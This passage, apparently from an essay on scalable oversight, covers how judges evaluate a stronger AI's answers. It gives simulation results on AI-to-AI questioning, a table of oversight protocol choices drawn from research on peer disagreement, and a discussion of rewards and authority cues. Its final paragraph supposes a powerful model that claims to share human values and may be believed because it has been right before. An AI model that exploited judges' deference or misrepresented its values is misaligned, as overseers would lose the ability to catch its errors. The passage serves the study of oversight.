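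Nobody has tested the method with human verifiers. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one AI questioned another, but these didn't follow the method's rules for checks and evidence. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of the wrong first answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67% of the right ones, counting only answers that Sonnet never changed. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Questioning an AI is therefore no safeguard if the questioner can't tell good replies from bad ones.

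The method also doesn't apply to questions without a definite answer, such as whether a research plan is wise. For those, a supervisor still has to weigh arguments.

### From peer conflict to oversight protocols

The conditions under which people learn from disagreement suggest several ways to design oversight. Researchers have tested only some of them with human judges.

| What helps in peer disagreement | Possible protocol choice | Evidence from human judges |
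|---|---|---|
| Producing one's own answer and reasons | Record the judge's answer and confidence before showing the AI's | Used in several studies, but without a comparison group that skipped this step |
| Reasons one can follow without trusting the partner | Require quotations, sources or calculations that the judge can check | Tested as part of debates about hidden texts, but not separately |
| Examining both answers | Show a case for each answer | Tested: no reliable overall gain when the AI was usually right, but better accuracy when it was wrong |
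| Objections that don't concern competence | Hide the AI's name, reputation and displays of confidence | Extrapolated from studies of peers and persuasion |
| Wanting to understand | Reward judges for accuracy, not for agreement or speed | Tested in part, with no clear benefit |
| Solving new problems alone | Test judges without AI some weeks later | Extrapolated |

Evidence from AI judges strongly supports having a judge record its own view first. When Zhou's judge had to commit to an answer before ruling on the one it was shown, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was just told to recompute the problem. But participants in both *Confirmation bias* studies also recorded their views first, and they still moved towards the AI. They were free to abandon their first answer, whereas Zhou's method accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own.

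That strict rule works only if the judge can solve the problem. A judge who is right 60% of the time would reject 40% of the AI's correct answers, and could accept up to 40% of its wrong ones. People can't solve many of the questions they need a stronger AI's help with. For these, the judge's recorded first view is more useful for showing when she has changed her mind, and in which direction, than for testing the AI's answer.

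The evidence on rewards is hard to interpret. In the first *Confirmation bias* study, some participants knew they could earn £6 if imitating their way of questioning helped the same AI do better on similar questions. Knowing this made no difference to their accuracy. In the second, later participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Earlier participants who had the AI's research list had done slightly worse than those without it. This difference disappeared among the later participants, but their instructions had also changed. The bonus did not stop people from becoming more confident in wrong answers. Research on peers also suggests some caution, because students who worked for a grade learned less from disagreement than those who wanted to understand. A bonus for accuracy might have a similar effect if judges experience it as a test of their ability.

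Hiding signs of authority can also hide how often an AI is right on a given kind of question, which a judge needs to know to decide how much weight its objection deserves. It would make more sense to show her that record and remove cues that have little to do with accuracy, such as a famous name or an emphatic tone.

Hiding the AI's answer may not be enough to keep the judge's view independent, because she can often guess the answer. *Confirmation bias* gives the example of someone deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. She knows what the model claims, and may be inclined to believe it because the model has been right about so much else.
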